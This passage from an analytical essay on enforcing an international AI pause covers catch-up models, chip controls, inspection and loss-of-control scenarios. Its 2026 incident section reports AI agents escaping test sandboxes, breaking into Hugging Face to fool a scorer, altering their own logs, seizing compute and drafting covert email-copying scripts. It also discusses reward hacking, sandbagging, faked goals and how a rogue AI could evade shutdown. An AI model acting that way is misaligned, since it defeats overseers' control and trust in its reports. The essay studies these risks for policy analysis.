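| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The 31.8 months effectively cover the whole 36-month pause in this example, because a programme that started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

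With equal compute, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the two countries could at least begin an agreement. China does not have equal compute now. Fithian told Nautilus that the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI.

China may still be a stronger follower than Gan's baseline assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, close to Gan's figure, but estimates that they would be only 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. In Gan's model, a follower that stays 13 to 14 months behind without diffusion has about 46 percent of the leader's research capacity, against 13 percent in the baseline. That is close to the table's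 case with 41 percent diffusion, where catching up takes 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. The comparison is rough, because ChinaTalk's estimate describes present models and Gan's scenario begins with more advanced ones.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, partly because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. This can be true even if a complete halt would be risky. In Gan's baseline, a leader that devoted just 0.86 percent of its compute to improving its models would never be overtaken, but the follower would get closer and the response window would shrink.

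Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This makes the pause more valuable, so the agreement lasts longer. In Gan's simulation, matching cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. The same cut in the game lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

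But Gan assumes that a breakout remains as dangerous as before, even though a country that cheated could still use what it had learned from the safety research. If the research cut the risks of a breakout and a race by 32 percent as well, Gan's formulas would give a critical window of 12.6 months, which is longer than the leader has even on the first day. The measure works best if the research makes existing models safer to live with but does little to make it safer to build stronger ones alone, and researchers may not be able to separate the two.

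### When a temporary lead would matter

Gan's dates are not forecasts. The monitoring cost and the payoffs are illustrative, and the growth of compute is an assumption. The pause itself might slow that growth.

Whether the follower wins also depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the example, the pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well short of surpassing human scientists in every field. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and nobody notices for the full 36 months. It passes the leader after a year, but then it has nobody to copy from, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the more advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's lead is decisive only if the follower can use it before then,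 perhaps to cripple the leader's data centres.

The leader wins that race because the pause is short. By Gan's equations, the follower would reach the more advanced AI alone after about 48 months, so it would finish first if the pause lasted longer than about 46 months. Plan A's pause would last five years, and many proposed pauses would last ten or more. An undetected lone project could therefore finish first under most of these proposals, if its compute did keep doubling every six months.

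That condition is crucial because a hidden stock of chips would not keep doubling if inspectors tracked every new chip. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute, close to the share of chips that Plan A assumes would stay hidden. With a fixed stock, the same equations imply that the project would take more than 20 years to catch up instead of four, and that this time would not shrink as the pause went on. The model is too simple to treat the 20 years as a prediction, and better algorithms could shorten it a lot. Still, in this model, stopping the growth of a cheater's hardware lengthens the catch-up time more than any of the changes in Gan's table.

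### Hardware overhang

During a pause, chips accumulate that nobody may use to train better models. This hardware overhang could let capability jump when training resumes. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles six times during a 36-month pause, growing 64-fold. When the leader restarts, it takes 3.6 months to make progress that would have taken 18 months without a pause. Its safety researchers have had three extra years, but they have much less time to examine each new model before a better one replaces it.

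A reader's comment on the blog AI Impacts explains why AI might be unusually prone to this. Many technologies advance only as fast as research on the technology itself, so nothing accumulates during a halt. AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause in frontier development.

The overhang might be smaller than Gan assumes. Companies that could not train new models would probably order fewer chips, and investors might put less money into chip factories. But customers would keep using existing models, and the chips that run those models can usually train new ones too. Revenue from AI services could therefore fund a large overhang even if every company obeyed the rules.

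### Replacing the chips

Some researchers would prevent the overhang by controlling hardware. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that a pause has to target chips. *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues that data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories.

The most developed version is the hardwired pause, in which factories would switch to making inference-only chips. At the extreme, they could build an approved model's structure and weights permanently into a chip's circuits.

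The economist Barry Eichengreen and two other supporters of the proposal, Fithian and Holliday, say in their Mint article that such model-specific chips already exist. They have been commercially unattractive because each loses its value when a better model comes out, a problem that a pause would remove. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutes and the chipmaker Cambricon, proposes a design of this type for a different reason, to reduce the energy that inference uses.

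Ordinary inference chips offer less protection. Scher and Thiergart note that Amazon's Inferentia, sold for running models, can be adapted for training without much effort. New chips would have to be designed to train models poorly, for example by performing operations in a fixed order, and a government that wanted to cheat would work hard to get around the restrictions. Scher and Thiergart estimate that suitable chips are one to four years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that new accelerators take even longer to displace the old ones.

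The response window could benefit sooner, because that depends on stopping the production of training chips, not on having their replacements ready. But AI companies would have to manage with their existing chips for perhaps several years, and they would press governments to let production resume. Governments would also have to register the old chips and check their use in the meantime. Fithian expects that they could find the vast majority, since businesses leave records when they buy expensive equipment and have to declare it to claim tax deductions. A state that deliberately hid chips would not leave such records.

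Inference-only chips would also do little about dangerous models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that any control on training has this weakness. Chips that run only approved models would help, but a cheater could keep running a dangerous model on older hardware.

More seriously, the hardwired pause weakens the threat that deters cheating in Gan's agreement, which is that the honest side will restart its own programme. In the baseline, this threat works only if the honest side can restart within about five months, the difference between the initial 12-month catch-up time and the 6.89-month critical window. A country that had replaced its training chips could not rebuild its stock that quickly. The hardwired pause would therefore have to rely on the cheater being very slow, or on some response other than resuming the race.

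Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would allow international "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work in full view. The preserves might also be held ready for an emergency restart. That would make the threat to restart more believable, but a country hosting a preserve would be tempted to seize it.

Limiting the data flow between groups of chips would be less drastic. One proposal would keep it below one gigabyte per second outside an authorised group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that chips with such limits built in do not exist yet. New training methods need less communication between chips, and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has worked out a limit that would stop frontier training but still allow legitimate large-scale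 computing.

### Keeping developers years away from danger

Another approach sets limits based on how long a cheater would need to develop the dangerous technology. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, a margin that negotiators called breakout time. The equivalent for AI would be the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to ones that are dangerous, for example because they could improve themselves without human help or enable a biological attack.

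Supporters of this approach want a margin of two to three years. They expect their estimates to be badly off, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. Governments could permit a stronger model but halve the number of chips each developer may have, or they could delete the strongest models to push everyone's starting point back. One version of the plan would delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The limits would tighten if somebody published a more efficient training method.

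A pause would control the supply of new chips through the machines that make them. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors. Centrifuges for enriching uranium are easier to obtain, because Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers can all provide the parts. A single lithography machine travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a Spanish version of their article. Delivering one secretly would be very difficult. China can make the next-best type of lithography machine, Fithian told Nautilus, but still needs other components from abroad.

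Controls on new chipmaking machines would not stop the installed ones from producing chips. Governments would have to limit the factories' output too, or the margin would disappear quickly. Suppose a breakout begun on the first day of the pause would take 36 months, and a cheater's research capacity doubles every year, as in Gan's model. A breakout begun a year later would take 26 months. After two years it would take about 17, and after three about 11, so even a generous margin would be gone well before the end of a ten-year pause.

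Breakout time is a better target than a fixed limit on training because it is what governments care about, but it is harder to measure for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and physicists know how much a bomb needs, but nobody knows how far today's models are from being able to improve themselves, and progress may speed up as they get closer. Deleting models is also hard to verify, since someone could hide a copy, and a cheater could still start from the best models that anyone can already download.

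### Inspection compared with promises

A rule-based agreement sets limits and relies on each country to keep them, perhaps with punishment for any country later found to have broken them. A verification-based agreement limits the lead a cheater can build, because each country can check the other continuously and respond. The cheater can advance alone only until inspectors notice and the other side restarts, whereas without inspections it could continue until somebody found out by chance or the pause ended.

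Suppose inspectors uncover a programme after four months and the leader needs one more month to restart. By the simple catch-up formula, the leader would still have 39 percent of its original lead if the cheating began on the first day of the pause, but only 2 percent if it began after two years. Verification can therefore limit what a cheater gains, but inspectors have to get faster as the pause goes on, unless governments also stop hardware growth.

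Inspectors might be able to use systems that companies already run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to the other country's AI companies, along with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. Inspectors could then check compliance with narrow rules, such as a ban on letting AI do research on its own. Using existing systems should make monitoring cheaper, and in Gan's model cheaper monitoring can extend the agreement by more than a year.

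But the same access could shorten the response window, because foreign inspectors would be reading the leader's code. If this doubled the rate of diffusion, the initial catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.2 under the simple formula. Better protection of research has the opposite effect. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, compared with 13.5 months if the follower's own research is cut by a quarter. An inspection scheme that reveals whether a company is training a model, but little about how, would therefore be much more useful than one that gives inspectors access to everything.

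## How an unrestricted AGI could lead to catastrophe

If the lone project builds an unrestricted AGI, its owners might keep control and use it to dominate other people, or they might lose control of it. A group that wants to cause mass harm might also get it through theft, a leak or a sale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, adds war between great powers to these dangers. It rates a national project that races to superintelligence as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low risk for misuse by outsiders, because a central project can keep its technology from spreading.

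AGI alone would not guarantee any of these outcomes. By definition it is only about as capable as skilled humans, so much depends on how many copies its owners can run and how quickly it improves.

### Owners who stay in control

For the owners to dominate other countries, five things must happen:

1. The AGI does what they ask.
2. They have enough chips to run many copies.
3. The copies give them a decisive advantage, for example in hacking, weapons or intelligence.
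4. They use that advantage before other countries catch up or attack the project.
5. They hold on to the power they gain.

Nobody knows how many chips one copy of an AGI would need. If running one at human speed took ten H100s, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could run 1,000 copies. Working 168 hours a week, they would do the work of about 4,200 people with 40-hour weeks. The 300,000 chips that might stay hidden under Plan A would do the work of about 126,000 people. A workforce that size would be very useful, but large governments already employ more skilled people. A small project would therefore probably need a much better system, or many more chips, to get past the third step.

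Dominating a country from within looks easier. A ruler normally depends on many officials, police and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 if AI keeps getting more efficient under human direction. Anthropic also warns that the same efficiency could aid authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation. A government with a loyal AGI could watch and manage a population with far fewer willing helpers.

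Against other countries, the fourth step is probably the hardest. An AGI might design a weapon quickly, but factories would still need time to build it, and nuclear-armed rivals could threaten to retaliate. Barnett and Scher list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as one of the difficult challenges a national project would face.

### Theft, leaks and sale

An AGI's weights are a file that somebody can copy. For a copy to lead to mass harm, it must reach people who want to cause such harm and have enough chips to run it. It must then help them do something they could not do without it, such as making a biological weapon. They must also get the materials, do the physical work and defeat any defences the victims have.

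A small group using an AGI to make a biological weapon may be easiest to stop during the physical work, because the model can give advice but someone still has to get equipment and use it without attracting attention. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence alone would be enough, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls that would stop a small group from building an AGI might not stop the group from using one.

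The owners' motives affect how likely the weights are to spread. A government that wants an advantage over everyone else has good reason to guard them, whereas a criminal group or a company short of money might sell access. Secrecy helps prevent theft because fewer people know there is anything to steal. But a project with a small security staff might not notice a theft, and if it did, it could not ask foreign police for help without revealing itself. Once several groups had copies, nobody could be sure of recovering them all.

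### An AGI that its builders cannot stop

Even owners who succeed in dominating others might not stay in charge. MIRI argues that advanced models would probably have their own goals and would "immediately or eventually end up with the power". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That could last for an hour or for ever. A lasting loss of control would require these steps:

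1. The AGI pursues something its builders did not intend.
2. They do not notice, or they notice and carry on.
3. It gets access to systems outside its permission.
4. It keeps running after they discover what it is doing.
5. It gains resources faster than people can take them away.

The first step can happen without any malice from the developers. They often train a model by rewarding it for good results, and the model may learn to get the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The developers may then miss the problem because, as MIRI points out, models can deliberately perform badly in tests, and some have already faked having the goals their developers wanted.

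People have their best chance of stopping the AGI at the fourth step, because a large model needs data-centre hardware whose owners can cut the power. To survive, the AGI would have to stay hidden, spread to many computers, or persuade somebody to protect it.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*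 (Forlini, 2026).

The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some also altered records of their own actions. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not know until a week later that its agents were responsible.

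The known damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customer data or interrupted services. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told a conference in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and that significant losses of control were already happening.

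Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. It found three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during security tests, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. In some of the year's incidents, developers had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Attacking a real company in the belief that it is simulated is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of bad goals than knowingly breaking out.

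The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). If each run had an independent 8 percent chance of such an action, the chance of at least one in 50 runs would be about 98 percent. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, but even a fairly rare failure becomes likely when a developer runs thousands of agents.

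The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents at least 80 times, though the two totals may not count the same things. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

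These incidents make the first three steps towards lasting loss of control hard to dismiss as speculation. They provide much less evidence about the other two, because none ended in lasting loss of control. They also came from developers with safety teams, which investigated them and published the findings. OpenAI's agents lacked some of the safeguards in its public products, and they had a lot of computing power to use on problems that might have been impossible. What happened in July is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary products behave, but a better guide to how an unrestricted AGI might behave under pressure.

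Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and nothing on that scale has happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to fix this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the July investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

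### What secrecy and haste change

OpenAI could ask outsiders to study its mistakes, but a secret project would find that very difficult because each outside evaluator might reveal it. Yet evaluators can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI doing AI research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. Anthropic now plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

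A lone project would also learn less from accidents. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected AI behaviour in September, starting with six. A secret project could read what other developers published, but if they had all halted, they would have few new incidents involving more advanced systems to report. The project's own accidents would be the only ones at the frontier, and nobody outside it could help explain them.

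Having few safety staff might matter less than it seems, because AI can do much of the monitoring. Anthropic screens every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and that staff see only about 50 of the most serious cases. A small team could review 50 cases a week if it trusted the automated checks.

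Safety work would not necessarily take much computing power. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of July. If a project's progress depended only on compute, using that 6 percent for development instead would shorten a five-year project by less than four months. Responding to warnings would cause more delay, because builders who take a warning seriously may have to stop training for months while they look for the cause.

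Haste would also push the builders to use the AGI in its own development. A project with few researchers would depend heavily on it to write code, design experiments and check results. But if the AGI had hidden goals, it could pass them on to its successor, and the builders might be relying on the same AGI to look for them. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors that using AI to build the next generation could pose a considerable safety risk.

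Secrecy could make a project safer in one way, because builders who fear discovery have good reason to keep their AGI off the internet, which also makes escape harder. They would be less likely than a commercial developer to connect it to thousands of customers' computers. This protection would last only until they wanted to use the AGI against somebody outside the project.

A small, slow project might also fail visibly before its system became dangerous. One of its weaker early models might attack an outside company or cause a fault that exposed the project. Suppose each new generation of model has a 30 percent chance of causing an incident that outsiders notice. The chance of at least one such incident would be 83 percent over five generations and 51 percent over two. Early warning is therefore more likely if the pause begins well before AGI than if the builders are only one or two generations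 away.

Outsiders would still have to recognise that an AI had caused the incident. In November 2026, technical faults disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. The causes turned out to be a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. People could just as easily mistake a real AI attack for an ordinary fault, and the project's owners would have a strong incentive to encourage that mistake.

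### How fast an AGI could improve itself

If AGI improved slowly into superintelligence, outsiders would have time to notice and insiders would have time to change their minds. Rapid improvement might not leave time for either, and it would make a hidden stock of chips much more valuable.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without additional researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research leads to better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

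r × x × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. x is the effect of AI on research, the proportional rise in research productivity when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. c is the effect of algorithms on capability, which the paper puts at about 6.5. If r is about 1, the product of all three reaches 1 only when x is at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, which is the paper's threshold. The paper roughly estimates that x has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which makes the product about 0.6.

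The size of that product matters enormously to a project with a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1 − f) times as long as the one before, where f is the strength of the loop. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months and that f stays constant. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by roughly a thousand.

| Strength of the loop, f | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
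|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% longer | 31 years | 8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 6.7 years | 8 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 2.6 years | 20 days |

If the feedback loop has a strength of 0.6, a secret project soon slows sharply, and inspectors have decades to find it. At 1.4, the project's last several gains probably come too quickly for governments to meet about them. If the strength stayed at 1.4, capability would become infinite after 33 months, which is impossible, so the loop would have to weaken at some point. Nobody knows whether that would happen before or after superintelligence.

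A shortage of compute could hold back an unrestricted AGI early on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a lone project with few chips could run short of compute for experiments even if its AGI had thousands of good ideas. An AI could also become very good at improving scores on AI research tests without getting much better at broader work, such as running a company or planning a war.

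Evidence from inside companies shows the loop getting stronger. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint, Claude worked at AL4 on 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

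An increase from 1 to 26 percent may speed up the whole only modestly, because the rest of the work can hold everything up. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI made 26 percent of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go 31 percent faster. If it did the same for 90 percent, the whole would go about five times faster. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck, so progress could speed up a lot once AI can do the review reliably too.

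Measurements of the overall pace are less settled. Anthropic had earlier found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise concluded in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much of the speedup came from AI. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

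The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so its pace could have doubled partly because it had more people. A lone project could not count on that growth. But Cunningham and colleagues say the return from AI has been rising, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their 9 percent also rests on reported productivity gains that vary widely, from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey to about 4 times in an Anthropic document. The threshold is therefore probably still ahead, but it may not be far away.

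### Whether loss of control means extinction

MIRI thinks extinction is the likely result if anybody builds superintelligence soon. It argues that developers barely understand how their systems work and have no reliable way to give them the right goals. A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to stop humans from switching it off, and it would be better than humans at anything they might do to resist. Barnett and Scher therefore think losing control would probably lead to extinction, though they do not call it certain.

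Many people disagree with MIRI. President Trump has dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". AI researchers are more worried than he is, but in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues used, about half or more put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent. Such surveys show that MIRI's view is not a consensus, but not where its argument might fail.

The rogue AI might never become much more capable than humans. If a shortage of chips stalls its self-improvement, it might commit terrible crimes and still lose to governments that can shut down data centres. Amodei's botnet would be a disaster of this kind, enormously expensive but survivable. This objection is stronger for an AGI on a small hidden site than for one that has already spread to millions of computers.

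Loss of control might also leave people alive but powerless. An AI could take over the economy and the armed forces without having a reason to kill everybody, especially if it still needed people to run power stations and factories. MIRI would answer that this need is temporary, because a superintelligence could eventually build machines to do the work. Whether it would then spare humans depends on its goals, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

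Much of the disagreement about a lone project is over whether its AGI would become superintelligent before anyone stopped it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the builders lose control, and a 90 percent chance that humanity dies out if a rogue superintelligence results. The risk of extinction by this route is then about 40 percent if a rogue AGI has a 90 percent chance of becoming superintelligent, and 4.5 percent if it has a 10 percent chance. Two people who agree with MIRI about the danger of superintelligence can therefore have estimates of the risk from a lone project that differ by a factor of nine.

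A further objection is that other AIs would oppose a rogue AI. Paul Christiano calls one version of this argument the strategy-stealing assumption. If people have AI systems they can trust, those systems can copy whatever methods a rogue AI uses to gain money, computing power and influence. The side that starts with more resources should therefore be able to keep most of them. The argument assumes that the trusted systems are about as capable as the rogue one. Under Plan A they might well be, but under a full halt everyone else would have to oppose the lone project's AGI with models from before the pause.

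## What the pausing side would have to defend itself with

Critics argue that a pause would leave people less able to defend themselves against a rogue AI. If a lone project's AI went rogue five years into a full halt, people would have to fight it with five-year-old models. In a race, several developers would have systems of similar strength, and some of those might help to stop a rogue one.

### The frozen-defenders argument

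The argument needs five premises:

1. Members of the pause stop improving their AI.
2. The lone project overtakes them, and its AI attacks, either on its owners' orders or against their wishes.
3. Only AI of about the same capability can stop the attack.
4. Members can't build that AI in time.
5. Without the pause they would already have had it, and it would have been on their side.

The first premise holds better for some treaties than for others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would still improve under a limit on training compute alone. Defenders would then fall behind more slowly. MIRI's draft also restricts research, so the argument is stronger against it. The argument is weakest against Plan A, in which members keep raising AI capability until the mid-2030s.

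The second premise leaves open how far ahead the AI would be when it attacked. An AI that expected its builders to replace it within months might act as soon as it had any chance, instead of waiting until it was sure to win. Defenders would then face a system only slightly better than their own. Secrecy also makes it difficult for an AI to spend years becoming indispensable to companies, governments and armies before it attacks. A secret project can't sell its AI to thousands of customers, so the AI would have to break in from outside.

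The third premise is the most disputed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that humans may find an AI produced by runaway self-improvement as hard to contain as a group of three-year-olds would find an adult. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, replies that the odds in a confrontation between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making society more resilient might be easier than solving alignment. Both could be right, because preparation could decide the outcome against an AGI with a few thousand chips but might achieve very little against a mature superintelligence.

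### What the defenders keep

Members would start with most of the world's computing power, since governments could probably declare and monitor the great majority of chips. They would also keep the best models from before the pause. If the pause began in late 2026, these would include GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability could help find and repair software weaknesses. Years of use would teach members when these models fail, which nobody would know about a new model when it was first used.

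Safety research could continue as well. In Gan's model, half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute that developers give it. Before the pause, safety gets 5 percent of compute and capability research gets 50 percent. If a pause moved all of that 50 percent to safety, knowledge would build up

0.5 + 0.5 × √(55 ÷ 5) ≈ 2.2

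times as fast. A year at this rate would cut the danger at every later stage to about 11 percent of what it would have been, compared with 36 percent at the usual rate. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that researchers can learn about future systems from existing ones.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the most capable model, disputes that assumption. It argues that a pause breaks a feedback loop, because researchers could test their ideas only on models they can already align pretty well. This objection is weaker now, because the incidents of 2026 showed that current models can behave in ways their developers neither wanted nor expected, which would give researchers plenty to study during a pause. But some failures may appear only in more capable systems, and research on frozen models could miss them.

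Safety knowledge also protects people only if whoever builds the next AI uses it. It would help members restart safely and might help them build better monitors, but it would not restrain a lone project that ignored it.

States would still have police, armies, spies and control over electricity. Cook and Pruet (2025), two scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that existing forces are enough. They argue that the current American defence programme predates capable machine intelligence and needs entirely new elements alongside the old systems. Nuclear deterrence might weaken too. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that AI could locate submarines or mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding. An attacker that could destroy them first would have less reason to fear retaliation.

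Finally, members could restart development. Finke considers an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they can stay ahead. The notice period in MIRI's draft is 12 months.

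Even if members kept their data centres ready, they would need four to six months to train a model comparable to Astra, and they would have to trust a new system built in a hurry. Four months would be fast enough against a project that others discovered while it was still building, but far too slow against an AI that had already escaped. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for an attack that comes without warning.

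### How far 99 times the compute would go

Suppose members hold 99 percent of the world's chips and the lone project holds 1 percent. To match the total work of the members' AI, the project must get 99 times as much useful work from each chip. If its efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the members' stays fixed, this takes

t = ln 99 ÷ ln g years.

According to MIRI, training efficiency has historically tripled each year. At that rate, the project would need 4.2 years. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, slightly faster than the upper end of the estimates for 2012 to 2023, the project would need 2.6 years.

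The table also shows smaller and larger hidden stocks, and a case in which a pause slows progress from 3 times a year to about 1.44 times a year, a third of the trend rate on a log scale.

| Project's share of chips | Members' advantage | Years to match at 1.44× a year | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 8.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 99 times | 12.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 18.9 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

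Finding nine tenths of a 1 percent stock would therefore give members about two extra years at the threefold rate. Slowing research to a third of its pace would give them more than eight extra years.

Members would not use all their chips for defence, because most would be serving customers. If only a tenth were available, the project would match them in 2.1 years at the threefold rate. But members might find ways to run their existing models with less computation, without making them more capable. If that raised their efficiency by half each year, the gap would only halve each year, and the project would need 6.6 years to match all their chips.

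The calculation also treats more efficient training as if it let the finished model do more work. A developer that trains the same model with a third of the operations saves compute in training, but each copy may need as many chips to run as before. The developer benefits if it uses the saving to build a better model, and the size of that benefit depends on how many weaker systems are as useful as one stronger system.

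Sometimes no realistic number of copies of a frozen model can make up for the project having a stronger one. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, and a system must get all of them right before anyone can tell whether the answer works. The frozen model gets each step right half the time, and the project's model gets it right 90 percent of the time. The project's model then solves the problem in 12 percent of attempts (0.9²⁰). The frozen model solves it about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰), so 99 copies working separately would have about a one in 10,000 chance. Members would need around 136,000 copies to have the same chance as a single attempt by the project's model.

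If members could check each step before going on to the next, the frozen models would almost certainly finish with 99 tries at every step. A large compute advantage is therefore useful for work that people can divide and check, such as searching millions of lines of code for known types of flaw. It's much less useful for inventing a new kind of defence or recognising a plan that no frozen model could have thought of. The 4.2-year estimate could be much too long in one field and too short in another.

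### Hacking, disease and persuasion

Attackers and defenders would also be doing different jobs, and one may be easier than the other, depending on the field. Researchers call this the offence-defence balance. An older model might be good enough where defence is easier, but even a model equal to the attacker's might fail where attack is easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure. Power and water systems often run old software that operators can't easily update, either because the system must never stop or because the developer has gone out of business. An attacker could make thousands of digital thermostats switch on and off together, causing power surges that burn out transformers, some of which would take years to replace. Software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

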